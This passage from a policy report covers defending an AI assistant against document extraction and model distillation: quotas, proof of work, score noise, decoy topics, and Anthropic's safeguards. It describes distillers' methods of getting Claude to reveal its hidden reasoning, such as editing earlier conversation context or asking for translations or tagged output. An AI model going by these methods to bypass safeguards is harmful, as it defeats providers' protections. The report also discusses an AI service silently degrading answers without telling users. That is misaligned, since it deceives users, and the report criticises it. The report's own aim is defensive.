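Short retention protects users but can hide a slow extractor. Someone who asks five questions a day needs 134 days to reach 670, and a log that goes back 90 days never shows more than 450 of them. The owner can avoid this by keeping different records for different periods. One possible schedule for the assistant is:

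| Record | Kept for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text of questions | Not stored, or 7 days for accounts under review | Checking an alarm |
| Request records | 90 days | Timing, templates and complaints about refusals |
| List of distinct documents for each account | While the account is active, and 12 months after | Slow extraction |
| Daily totals without user identifiers | No fixed limit | Setting quotas |

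The long-lived list contains no dates or questions. If the list still reveals too much, the owner can leave out public documents and track only those that need protection.

Few people need access to the logs. Staff who review alarms can work with pseudonyms, while someone else holds the key that links the pseudonyms to accounts and uses it only when a case requires it. The system should also record who reads the logs.

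Outside contractors need the same restrictions, and users need to know that contractors may read their conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy because people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. An owner who sends flagged questions to an outside reviewer should first remove names and contact details and disclose the practice in the privacy notice.

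## Responding when a limit is reached or extraction is suspected

An account that has received 500 of the assistant's documents may belong to someone extracting the collection or to a librarian checking it. When abuse is rare, most alarms are false, so the owner needs some responses that do little harm to honest users and should save the harshest for the strongest evidence. The table lists seven responses, roughly from least to most harmful.

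| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What it costs an abuser | How a user can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a retry time | The user has reached a published limit | A wait, or another account | Ask for a higher limit |
| Slower answers | Unusually fast or steady use | Time | Report the delay, which also ends by itself |
| Challenge | Signs that a script is asking the questions | Computing time, or a fee to a solving service | Ask for another kind of check |
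| Lower quota | Several signals together, or repeated blocked requests | More days or more accounts | Explain the use to a member of staff |
| Less detailed answers | Signs of copying, such as a high document total | A worse copy | Ask staff to restore full answers |
| Charge for blocked requests | A block by a filter that is very rarely wrong | Money for every failed try | Claim a refund with the request's reference number |
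| Suspension | Strong evidence, such as linked accounts, that a person has checked | A new account | Get written reasons and a review by someone else |

How much harm each measure does depends on the user. A one-cent charge harms a company less than vague answers do, but it could shut out someone without a payment card.

### Refusals, delays and challenges

Reaching a limit isn't evidence of abuse, so the refusal message shouldn't suggest it. The owner should state the limit, when it resets, and how to request more questions. A public body should also add a phone number or a link to the documents, because some people will have an urgent question.

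A refusal based on a request's content needs a different message from a rate limit, since waiting won't help. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when one of its safety filters blocks a request, the API returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a note that the model refused and, usually, the category of the problem. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for an empty answer.

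Slowing an account works against floods of requests but barely affects slow extraction. If the assistant normally takes four seconds to answer and the owner adds 20, a script that asks one question at a time gets 3,600 answers a day instead of 21,600. The owner also has to limit simultaneous requests, or the script will just send more at once. For an extractor already limited to 50 questions a day, the delay adds only about 17 minutes.

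A challenge requires the visitor to complete a task that is easy once but tedious thousands of times, such as solving a picture puzzle or confirming an email address. Puzzles can exclude people with poor eyesight, and they are cheap to get around. Copying half of the assistant's documents takes roughly 670 questions, so if a solving service charges $2 per 1,000 puzzles, solving one per question costs an extractor about $1.34.

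### Proof of work

Proof of work is a challenge for the visitor's device, which has to finish a small computation before it gets an answer:

1. The server sends the device a random string.
2. The device adds a number to the string and calculates a hash of the result. It tries one number after another until the hash begins with, for example, 20 zero bits.
3. The device sends back the number that worked, and the server checks it with a single hash.

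Each try has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success, so the device needs about a million tries on average. Each additional zero bit doubles the average number of tries.

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed this defence against model extraction in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). They set each puzzle's difficulty by how much answering the query would reveal about the model, which they estimated with tools from differential privacy. Extractors' queries tended to reveal more, so extractors got harder puzzles. In experiments on image classifiers, the scheme increased the computation an extractor needed by up to 100 times and at most doubled it for ordinary users. It would be harder to give the two groups different puzzles on a chatbot, where a distiller's questions can look like anyone else's. In *Let Them Steal* (2026), Dai and Dong count proof of work among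 the defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users.

Website owners now use proof of work mainly against AI crawlers. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a browser solve a puzzle before opening a site, then stores a cookie so the browser doesn't have to repeat the work on every page. It stops crawlers that can't run the puzzle's code. In August 2025, however, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some AI crawlers had begun solving the puzzles.

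The burden falls most heavily on people with slow devices. The table shows the average time to solve the 20-bit puzzle at assumed speeds.

| Device | Hashes per second | Time per question | Time for 670 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 50,000 | 21 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Laptop | 500,000 | 2 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Rented graphics processor | 1 billion | 0.001 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

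At these speeds, one rented processor could solve 28.8 million puzzles, one for each exchange in the Alibaba campaign, in a little over eight hours. Puzzles that need a lot of memory narrow the speed gap between devices but don't close it. In 2025, some phone users reported waiting up to two minutes for Anubis on a site run by GNOME, a free software project. Proof of work is therefore a poor defence against extraction, though it is a reasonable one against careless crawlers.

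### Lower quotas and suspensions

Lowering an account's quota works best against someone who has to try repeatedly. An attacker asking 50 questions a day needs about a week for an even chance of extracting one reasoning trace from GPT-6.2 Astra, and would need about 70 days at five questions a day. The tool's owner could cut the quota after several blocked requests and restore it automatically after a week with no further blocks, so that honest users who never appeal still get their full quota back.

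Suspension costs an abuser the price of a replacement account, so the tool's owner can estimate its effect by dividing that price by the number of questions the abuser can ask before each suspension. If a new account costs $1 and the abuser asks 50 questions before the owner suspends it, each question costs two cents. Without a quota, an abuser who asks 10 questions a minute for two hours before being suspended could ask 1,200, at less than a tenth of a cent each. A quota therefore makes suspension more effective by limiting how much an abuser can extract through each account before anyone notices.

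Suspension can cut honest users off from a service they depend on. A member of staff should check the evidence before suspending an account, and the notice should give the reason, a way to reply and a date for a decision. In the meantime, the operator could still allow the user five questions a day. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, which could include suspension from a public service.

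### Anthropic's measures against distillation

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic combined several of these responses to stop distillers from extracting Claude's reasoning, and described them on 12 October. The reasoning is valuable for training other models. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a coding test, against 71.8 percent for those trained on summaries. 许 describes three layers of defence, which restrict what users can do with Claude's earlier reasoning, block attempts to extract it, and make it harder for accounts to keep trying.

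#### Restrictions on reused reasoning

A program that holds a conversation with Claude through the API resends the whole conversation with each new message, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning so that the program can't read it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers found that editing the part of the conversation before the encrypted reasoning could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

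Anthropic's API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. If they differ, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the reasoning and continue. For models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the check covers only API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account.

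Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so a distiller can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards. On several models, Claude can read back reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue with the same transcripts from a new account.

These checks also affect honest developers. Many programs edit earlier messages to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the tools that Claude can use. Their developers have to either rewrite that code or let the API drop the reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase the amount of text the model writes, and therefore the bill. The company offers replacements for the most common edits, but those for shortening conversations and changing tools are still in beta.

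#### Classifiers

The second layer is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent and says the classifier has blocked new methods, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

Some legitimate requests look like extraction attempts. Developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists this among the common causes of a block. It advises them to ask for a short explanation instead, or to read the summaries of Claude's reasoning that the API provides. If a reworded request still fails, they can contact support and include the request ID.

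Even if few requests are blocked on average, a developer who uses the same field in every request could have nearly all of them blocked. A quick answer from support matters more to that developer than the average rate.

#### Limits, charges and bans

Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. The charge applies to three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and reasoning extraction. In other categories, such as cybersecurity, Anthropic doesn't charge for requests that it blocks before any output. All blocked requests still count towards the customer's rate limits.

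Charging for blocked requests ends free experimentation, but it is a serious deterrent only when the filter already stops nearly every attempt. Suppose an extractor sends 5,000-token prompts and pays the input price charged by the assistant's supplier, $2 per million tokens. Each blocked request then costs one cent. If one try in 500 succeeds, the extractor pays about $5 in failed tries for each reasoning trace, or $5 million for a million traces. If half of the tries succeed, the failed ones add only one cent per trace.

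Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. Bans alone had not stopped the earlier campaigns, whose operators replaced banned accounts with new ones.

#### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

The early evidence behind Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 percent, mentioned earlier, covers only some of the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The range is also wide, since distillers who had been extracting a billion reasoning tokens a week would now get between 10 million and 100 million.

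The figure doesn't include ordinary answers, so a distiller who stopped collecting reasoning and took only final answers would help lower it while still copying the model. In its one-line description of the post, Anthropic nevertheless makes the broader claim that it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 percent. The company can also count only the extraction it recognizes, so neither total would include extraction by a method it hasn't discovered.

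Nobody can attribute the fall to usage limits alone, because Anthropic introduced them alongside the encryption checks, classifiers, charges and bans. The charges had been in force for only 18 days when Anthropic published the result. Anthropic itself could separate some of these measures' effects.

On Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the check on edited conversations applies only to new accounts, so Anthropic could compare how much reasoning distillers extract through new and old accounts. The comparison would be imperfect because distillers can buy old accounts.

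A fall in distillation at one company also doesn't mean an equal fall overall. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection, and urges other developers and resellers to adopt similar defences.

The measures cost Anthropic money because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of paid tokens and gave up what it calls meaningful revenue. At the prices of the assistant's supplier, each trillion tokens would be worth $2 million to $10 million. The owner of a free tool has the opposite incentive, because its bill falls whenever an extractor leaves.

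### Noisier scores

An owner can keep answering a suspected extractor but make the answers less useful. A retrieval tool could draw on fewer documents or stop quoting them. If a model returns scores, such as the probability of each possible answer, the owner can round them, withhold them or add noise. Scores help someone copy the model because they show how close the other answers came to being chosen.

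*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose how much random noise to add to the scores that flagged accounts receive. The system leaves other accounts' scores unchanged. For example, if the model scores two options 4 and 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score puts the lower-scoring option ahead 8 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, this rises to 24 percent.

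The same noise can reduce accuracy much more in a model whose scores are close together than in one whose scores are far apart. Caliber therefore measures S, the median gap between a model's top two scores on a set of test questions, and expresses the noise as v = σ²/S², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With a median gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, v is 0.25. As v rises, accuracy falls along a similar curve for different models, so an owner can choose a target accuracy and calculate the noise that produces it.

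Across more than 30 combinations of model and test, Caliber missed its accuracy targets by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 percent when the team fitted a curve to each model. Individual misses could be larger. The language model Qwen2.5-7B normally scored 71.6 percent on a broad test of knowledge. When the team aimed for 90 percent of that score, or 64.4 percent, they missed by about 1.8 points.

An extractor can reduce the noise in the scores by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging M answers reduces the noise variance from v to v/M, so going from 1 to 0.05 takes 20 repeats. With a quota of 50 questions a day, the extractor would get usable scores for only two different questions. The owner can also calculate the noise from the question itself, so that repeats return the same scores. The extractor then has to find different wordings that the model treats in the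 same way.

Wang and colleagues prove that when a service adds noise to its scores, no method can guarantee a given accuracy for one question's scores with fewer repeated queries than averaging. But an extractor can train a student model on thousands of noisy answers, which can average out some of the errors without accurate scores for any particular question. The minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model under this defence is still unknown. In the team's experiments, the copies generally got worse as the noise increased.

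Caliber offers little to the assistant, which returns text and can withhold its scores. It also harms any honest customer whom the provider flags by mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more aggressively because a mistake now adds noise instead of causing a ban. But a customer who uses the model to sort medical letters might prefer a ban to a higher error rate that they might not notice.

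### Decoy knowledge

Dai and Dong try to waste an extractor's query budget on true but useless facts. Their system, Knowledge Trap, has three parts:

1. **A network of decoys.** A language model suggests obscure topics that resemble the tool's subject, such as the ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The team keeps a topic only if training on it barely improves a test model. The medical and financial networks each contain 1,500 topics, and each topic leads to three others.
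2. **A suspicion score.** The score rises with the length of a question, with words such as "explain" and "define", and with the number of questions in the session.
3. **Bait.** Once the score passes a threshold, the tool adds a sentence to each answer that mentions a decoy topic. If the extractor asks about it, the answer leads to more decoys.

The team tested Knowledge Trap on GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, allowing the extractor 100 to 2,000 questions. The extractor chose its next question partly from topics in earlier answers. Knowledge Trap reduced the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 6.2 percent, a small effect. It is weaker against extractors who don't follow up on earlier answers, and an extractor can delay the bait by splitting the questions across several sessions.

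Dai and Dong found no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, whom they represented with questions from standard tests. Real users might fare worse. With the experiments' settings, a question of at least eight tokens that contains words such as "explain" can start with a score of 0.50, which passes the 0.60 threshold once the session has used about a seventh of the extractor's expected budget. If the owner set that budget to 50 questions, the tool could start adding bait at a student's eighth question. The added sentences are true, but a person asking about a diagnosis could find a reference to ancient medicine confusing, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect that.

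### Open refusal or silent degradation

Noise and decoys work best if the extractor doesn't know about them. An extractor who gets an open refusal knows which prompt failed and can change it and try again. If the tool quietly gives worse answers, as the US agencies' advisory recommends for suspected distillers, the extractor may spend weeks collecting poor training data.

Silently degrading answers is more likely to deceive an honest user than to deceive a large extractor. Someone with many accounts can send questions with known answers from several of them and compare the results. If degradation lowers accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, about 350 test questions on each of two accounts give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A campaign with thousands of accounts can easily run this test. A student with one account has no other results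 to compare and will probably trust the answers.

Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that some requests related to advanced AI development would go to a less capable model without notifying the user. The safeguard was aimed at people building competing AI systems rather than at extraction, but it raised the same question of whether to tell users when a restriction affects them.

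AI researchers objected, and some opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading laboratory should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security, but dropped the secrecy the day after the release. It said that flagged requests would visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and apologized.

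Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current system. Requests for restricted AI work, which includes AI chip design and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, now switch to Opus 5. In Claude's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. They can also report a wrong block. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer.

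The notice also helps users find the cause of a mistake. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Without a notice, the user would see only a worse answer.

An owner can be open about the response without revealing how the detection works. The assistant could tell a suspected extractor that it has reduced their quota to five questions a day because their use resembles automated copying, and explain how to appeal. It doesn't have to say that a total of 500 documents triggered the alarm, or which other accounts are under review.

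## Setting limits that heavy users can work within

So far, this report has assumed that the assistant has a quota of 50 questions a day. To choose a real quota, the assistant's owner needs to know how many questions legitimate users ask and how long an extraction would take under that quota. A tight quota harms heavy users most. These are legitimate people or programs that ask far more questions than the typical user.

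### A procedure for setting the quota

1. Measure how many questions each legitimate user asks on their busiest day.
2. Set the daily quota just above a chosen percentile of those figures.
3. Calculate how many days an extraction would take under that quota.
4. Compare the result with the number of days before someone would notice. If the extraction would finish first, change the tool's design as well as the quota.

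The first step requires a few weeks of logs from a dry run, in which the software records the requests a limit would have refused but still answers them. Wikimedia's engineers planned a dry run to find baselines for their 2026 API limits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. If a limit is already in force, the owner has to count refused requests too, because the answered ones alone would suggest that nobody needs more than the limit allows. The owner should also leave out accounts under investigation, or an extractor's use will raise the percentile.

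Suppose the assistant has 5,000 accounts. In one month, half of them send at most 6 questions on their busiest day, 99 percent send at most 45, and 99.9 percent send at most 180. A daily quota of 50 questions would affect at most 50 accounts during the month, and a daily quota of 200 would affect at most five. Averages would hide days of heavy use, since a student who asks 60 questions the night before a deadline and none for the rest of the month averages two a day.

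Setting a limit by percentile also gives every user equal weight. In *API rate limits*, a Wikimedia Phabricator ticket about logged-in users, staff estimated that a cap of 5,000 requests an hour would affect fewer than 0.1 percent of them, or about 20 people in a given hour. But those 20 were among the most active volunteers, and the cap could have broken the site for them in confusing ways. The owner should find out who is above a percentile before using it to set the limit.

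Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for research publications, did this before it changed its limits in December 2025. Its API receives about a billion requests a month, and it estimated that the change might affect around 40 users a week. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* (2025) reports that in every case staff had seen, the user could get the same results by sending requests more slowly. Whether users can do this is a useful second test, since a researcher can plan around a delay much more easily than around a refusal.

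### How long an extraction takes

The third step rearranges the earlier formula for account clusters to give the time:

```
days = queries needed / (quota × accounts)
```

Yao and colleagues found that reaching 70 percent of a 1,000-document collection took between 568 and 4,040 queries, which are the best available figures for the number needed. Their tools drew on ten documents per answer, so the table assumes for now that the assistant does the same. The table rounds part days up to whole days.

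| Daily quota per account | Accounts | Easiest collection (568 queries) | Hardest collection (4,040 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 12 days | 81 days |
| 50 | 20 | 1 day | 5 days |
| 200 | 1 | 3 days | 21 days |
| 10 | 1 | 57 days | 404 days |
| 10 | 20 | 3 days | 21 days |

For the fourth step, suppose staff review the accounts with the most distinct documents every week and take two days to check a suspicious one. They could then need nine days to stop an extractor. A daily quota of 50 questions would keep a single account below 70 percent for that long, since reaching 70 percent takes at least 12 days. But the account could still ask 450 questions in those nine days, and the easiest collections lost half of their documents in about 200.

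A safer method is to start from the largest tolerable loss. The quota per account is the number of queries that would cause that loss, divided by the number of days it takes to notice and by the number of accounts. Keeping one account from reaching half of an easy collection in nine days requires a quota of about 22 questions a day. If 20 accounts work together, the quota has to fall to one question a day, which would make the assistant useless.

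No quota on questions can let a legitimate researcher through and stop a cluster of accounts that asks just as many. A researcher allowed 200 questions a day passes 568 on the third day, and so does a cluster of 20 accounts allowed ten questions each a day. The researcher may have spent all three days on pension rules and seen 40 documents, while the cluster may have seen 700.

The formula gives a similar result for distillation. The accounts behind the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would have needed 14 days to complete their exchanges at 50 a day each.

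### Changes that help more than a lower quota

Drawing on fewer documents per answer slows every extractor, however many accounts they have. The assistant actually draws on three, which raises the minimum for 70 percent coverage from 70 questions to 234. If the measured counts grow in the same proportion, an extractor would need between about 1,900 and 13,500 questions. With a daily quota of 50, that would take one account 38 to 270 days instead of 12 to 81, and 20 accounts 2 to 14 days. Proportional growth is an assumption, but it roughly fits the earlier experiment with five and ten documents per answer.

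A monthly cap on the distinct documents each account can receive limits copying directly. With a cap of 100, an account cannot collect 700 documents before the seventh month, no matter how many questions it asks. The owner can choose the cap with the same procedure, using the number of distinct documents each legitimate user receives in a month.

Researchers who need the whole collection can apply for a higher quota. The application can be four lines long, stating who is asking, for what purpose, how many questions they need, and until when. Staff can then allow, for example, 200 questions a day for three months, and if the account's document total climbs, they know why and whom to ask. Fraudsters also apply, as they did to Anthropic's research and education programmes, so staff should confirm each application using the contact details the applicant's institution publishes.

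Some material doesn't belong in a public tool. If 60 of the 1,000 documents contain personal details, an extractor who knows what to ask for could reach them all in as few as 20 questions, less than half of one day's quota. No quota that suits the public will protect so few documents, but the owner can move those 60 to a separate tool for staff or named researchers. If the other 940 are already public, the owner can then drop the document cap and offer them as a download.

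Combining a generous short-term limit with a tighter long-term one can also favour people, who tend to work in bursts, over scripts, which can run every day. In the Wikimedia ticket, one engineer suggested allowing established users perhaps 100,000 requests an hour but only 240,000 a day, so that a volunteer could finish a large task quickly while a scraper gained little by running all night. The assistant's owner could replace the limit of 50 questions a day with limits of 100 a day and 150 a week. The student with 60 questions before a deadline would then get them all answered. With ten documents per answer, an extractor using a single account would reach 70 percent of the easiest collection on day 23 instead of day 12, and 70 percent of the hardest on day 184 instead of day 81. Anyone who asks 40 questions every working day would exceed the weekly limit, so the owner would first need to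 check the logs for such users.

### Who the heavy users are

Researchers usually reach the daily quota first, and then the document cap. A systematic review of the assistant's guidance might take 2,000 questions, or 40 days at 50 a day, and the researcher can't sample only the popular documents without biasing the study. Researchers also tend to be new to the service. Wikimedia's staff expected that people who need very high limits but have no editing history would typically be working on a "university research project", and concluded that they need a way to request higher limits.

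Auditors and journalists who test whether a public tool gives correct and consistent advice send the same question many times. Asking 100 questions in five wordings, four times each, also comes to 2,000 requests, but the answers may draw on only 200 documents. The auditor can use up a quota on questions and looks like someone trying to extract a memorized passage. A public body has a particular reason to set limits that allow for audits, since a tight quota would make its own mistakes harder to find.

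A class can hit a limit even if none of its students is a heavy user. Thirty students who open the assistant at the start of a lesson send 30 requests within a minute, often from one IP address. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic*, the plan for the foundation's new limits, cites college campuses as an example of where strict limits by IP address block legitimate use. Giving students accounts or a class code solves most of this problem.

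People who use assistive software may need more requests to get the same result. Speech recognition can mishear a question, so the user has to ask it again. A program that turns answers into plain language might send each one back to the assistant as a second request, so a quota of 50 would cover only 25 questions. Short session time limits also affect these users more. An owner who counts only questions won't know why these users send more of them, so the refusal message should give them an easy way to explain and get a higher quota without proving a disability.

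Software agents send requests in bursts and retry when something fails. An agent that needs 30 answers for one task will reach a limit of 10 requests a minute almost immediately, but it can wait, which a person may be unwilling to do. Clear retry times and a limit on simultaneous requests therefore suit agents better than a larger burst allowance.

Volunteers often depend on tools they did not write and may not be able to fix. When Wikimedia introduced its first new limits in March 2026, Piotr Gackowski, one of the volunteers they were meant to protect, wrote that two tools he used to describe images had effectively stopped working for him. He had been making more than 100,000 edits a month for three years. Kinzler (2026), a principal software engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, replied that the foundation did not want to break community tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial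 scrapers". The tools would work again if their maintainers either made users log in or moved the tools to Wikimedia's own servers.

### What public data services offer above their defaults

Several public read-only services have dealt with heavy users for years. NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* sets the rules for the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which runs the medical literature database PubMed. SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* sets them for company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* covers Wikipedia and its sister projects, and OpenAlex's *Authentication & Pricing* covers a free catalogue of research works. Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, gives the latest position on higher limits for arXiv, the repository of research papers.

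| Service | Default | With free identification | Above that | Bulk copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI | 3 requests a second | 10 a second with a key | By written request | PubMed records |
| arXiv | 1 request every 3 seconds | No keys yet | By request, but increases were on hold in May 2026 | Papers and metadata |
| SEC | 10 requests a second | The same | No higher tier listed | Archives rebuilt every night |
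| MediaWiki | 500 requests an hour | 10,000 an hour for logged-in bots | Very high for approved bots; research access on request | Snapshots |
| OpenAlex | $0.10 of use a day, about 100 searches | $1 a day, about 1,000 searches | Prepaid use or a yearly plan | The whole database, free |
| Crossref | 5 single records or 1 search a second | 10 single records or 3 searches with an email address | Paid service | A yearly file |

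Even arXiv's limit allows 28,800 requests a day, 576 times the assistant's quota. These services only need limits to protect their servers, because looking up stored records costs little and most of their data is already public. An owner who pays for a language model and whose tool holds private documents can copy how these services grant more access, but can't set limits as high as theirs.

#### Free keys and contact details

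Registering for a free key takes a minute and lets the tool's owner contact the user if something goes wrong. NCBI allows one key per account and says it will try to reach a program's developer before blocking access. This protects honest users, because a runaway script is usually a mistake that its author would gladly fix.

Crossref asks for even less, only an unverified email address in each request, to give a user the higher limits. Since July 2026 it has also counted use by email address, to stop people from spreading requests over many network addresses. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) warns that a group whose members all send the same general email address will share one limit.

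Identification can fail for honest users too. In January 2026, Wikimedia's servers began refusing logins from the Wiki Education Dashboard, a site that teachers use to run Wikipedia assignments. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026), the site wasn't sending the description of itself that Wikimedia's policy requires, and the foundation had begun applying stricter limits to programs that leave it out. The site's traffic hadn't changed much, so its maintainers had no warning. Before starting to enforce an old rule, an owner should write to the known users who break it.

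#### Tiers based on a record of good use

Wikimedia also raises limits for people with a history on its sites. Its engineers proposed to treat a user as established after seven days and 1,000 edits. A commenter objected that 1,000 was far too high, since few scrapers would make even 50 edits when they could change IP addresses instead. The commenter thought it better to start with an easy requirement and tighten it if necessary. An engineer answered that making 50 edits, or even 1,000, is easier than constantly changing addresses because a scraper has to do it only once. A script could make one edit on each of many wikis and reach 1,000 without anybody noticing.

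The engineer is right about determined scrapers, but the commenter's rule suits a service with public data, where a few scrapers do little harm. For private documents, an account's document cap shouldn't rise automatically with its age or activity, because an extractor can build up both by waiting.

#### Payment

Charging for use lets an owner grant more of it without judging users' purposes. OpenAlex charges by the type of call. Looking up a single record is free, 1,000 searches cost $1, and 1,000 downloads of a paper's full text cost $10. Every response includes its price, so a researcher can run one query and work out what the rest will cost. A user who runs out can prepay for more, and OpenAlex's *Overview* lists a plan with $100 of use a day for $10,000 a year.

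Charges exclude people without a card or a budget, which is a serious drawback for a public body. They also do almost nothing to protect documents. At two cents a question, an extractor would pay $38 for the 1,900 questions needed to reach 70 percent of an easy collection.

#### Approved access for research

NLM, the library that runs NCBI, says NCBI will raise a key's limit above 10 requests a second for users who write in with documented reasons. Wikimedia can give research projects free access to its commercial service, and OpenAlex says academic researchers can often get higher limits at no charge. Staff make the decision in all three cases, so these arrangements work only if someone reads the requests. Maltzan wrote in May that arXiv had to delay any increases while it dealt with very high load and server errors, and that it would probably introduce keys when it replaces the system.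 A delay like that doesn't help a doctoral student with a deadline. An owner should promise an answer within, say, five working days and automatically grant a modest increase if staff miss that date.

#### Off-peak batches

NCBI asks users to run large jobs at weekends or between 9 pm and 5 am Eastern time on weekdays. This costs a service with its own servers almost nothing. The assistant's owner pays by the token at any hour, so night-time use saves money only if the supplier discounts work that can wait, though it still keeps the tool responsive during the day. An owner could accept a file of 500 questions from an approved researcher and return the answers by morning, which is easier for both sides than ten days of hitting a quota. The batch still has to count towards the document cap.

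#### Bulk downloads

When data is open, offering it as a bulk download removes most of the demand for high limits. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes the agency's nightly archives as the most efficient way to fetch large amounts of data. Crossref suggests that heavy users start from its yearly file and use the API only for recent additions. *Bulk Access Overview* lists copies of arXiv's papers on Amazon's cloud and on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's commercial service, gives free accounts 5,000 requests a month and a fresh snapshot twice a month (*Enhanced Free API Accounts*).

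A download helps people who want the documents. The auditor wants the assistant's answers, which no archive contains, and still needs a higher quota.

### A set of limits for the assistant

Suppose the owner has moved the 60 sensitive documents elsewhere, and that the other 940 are licensed reports that the assistant may draw on but the owner may not give away. The limits could then look like this:

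| User | Questions | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | 100 a day and 150 a week | 100 a month |
| Class with a code | 50 a day for each student, 1,000 a week together | 300 a month together |
| Approved auditor | 200 a day for one month | 200 in total |
| Approved researcher | 200 a day for three months | Agreed for each project |

All of them keep the limits of 10 questions a minute and two requests at a time. The class code has a higher limit of 60 questions a minute for the whole class, so everybody can start at once. The earlier estimate of 30 students with 22 questions each comes to 660, well within the weekly allowance. The auditor's 2,000 questions take ten days.

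A single free account would need until the seventh month to receive 70 percent of the documents. If 20 unlinked accounts each received 100 documents chosen at random, together they would hold about 89 percent of the collection, since the chance that all 20 miss a given document is (1 − 100/940)^20, or 11 percent. At 100 questions a day each, this could take only a few days. The owner can slow them by giving new accounts a lower document cap and counting linked accounts together, but should assume that a patient party with enough accounts will eventually get most of the licensed reports. If that is unacceptable under the licence, those reports shouldn't be in the public tool either.

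### How AI subscriptions changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions set limits for far more people, and they changed them often in these two years. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, on top of the existing five-hour limits, and expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that some people ran its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and that one "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". According to VentureBeat, the company also mentioned account sharing and resale, and it let subscribers who ran out buy more usage at API prices. Many subscribers still complained that the company was penalizing everyone for the actions of a few.

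Anthropic's five-hour usage limits became less predictable in March 2026. The company doubled them outside weekday peak hours from 13 to 28 March, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). By the end of the month, it had also made the limits run out faster during peak hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the company explained this change only after days of complaints, in a staff member's posts on X. About 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, but only around 2 percent of those on the most expensive plan would.

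In May, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on its Pro and Max plans and doubled the tool's five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes both changes to new computing capacity. The peak-hour reduction, introduced in March, had lasted less than three months, and users who had moved their work to the evening could return to peak hours.

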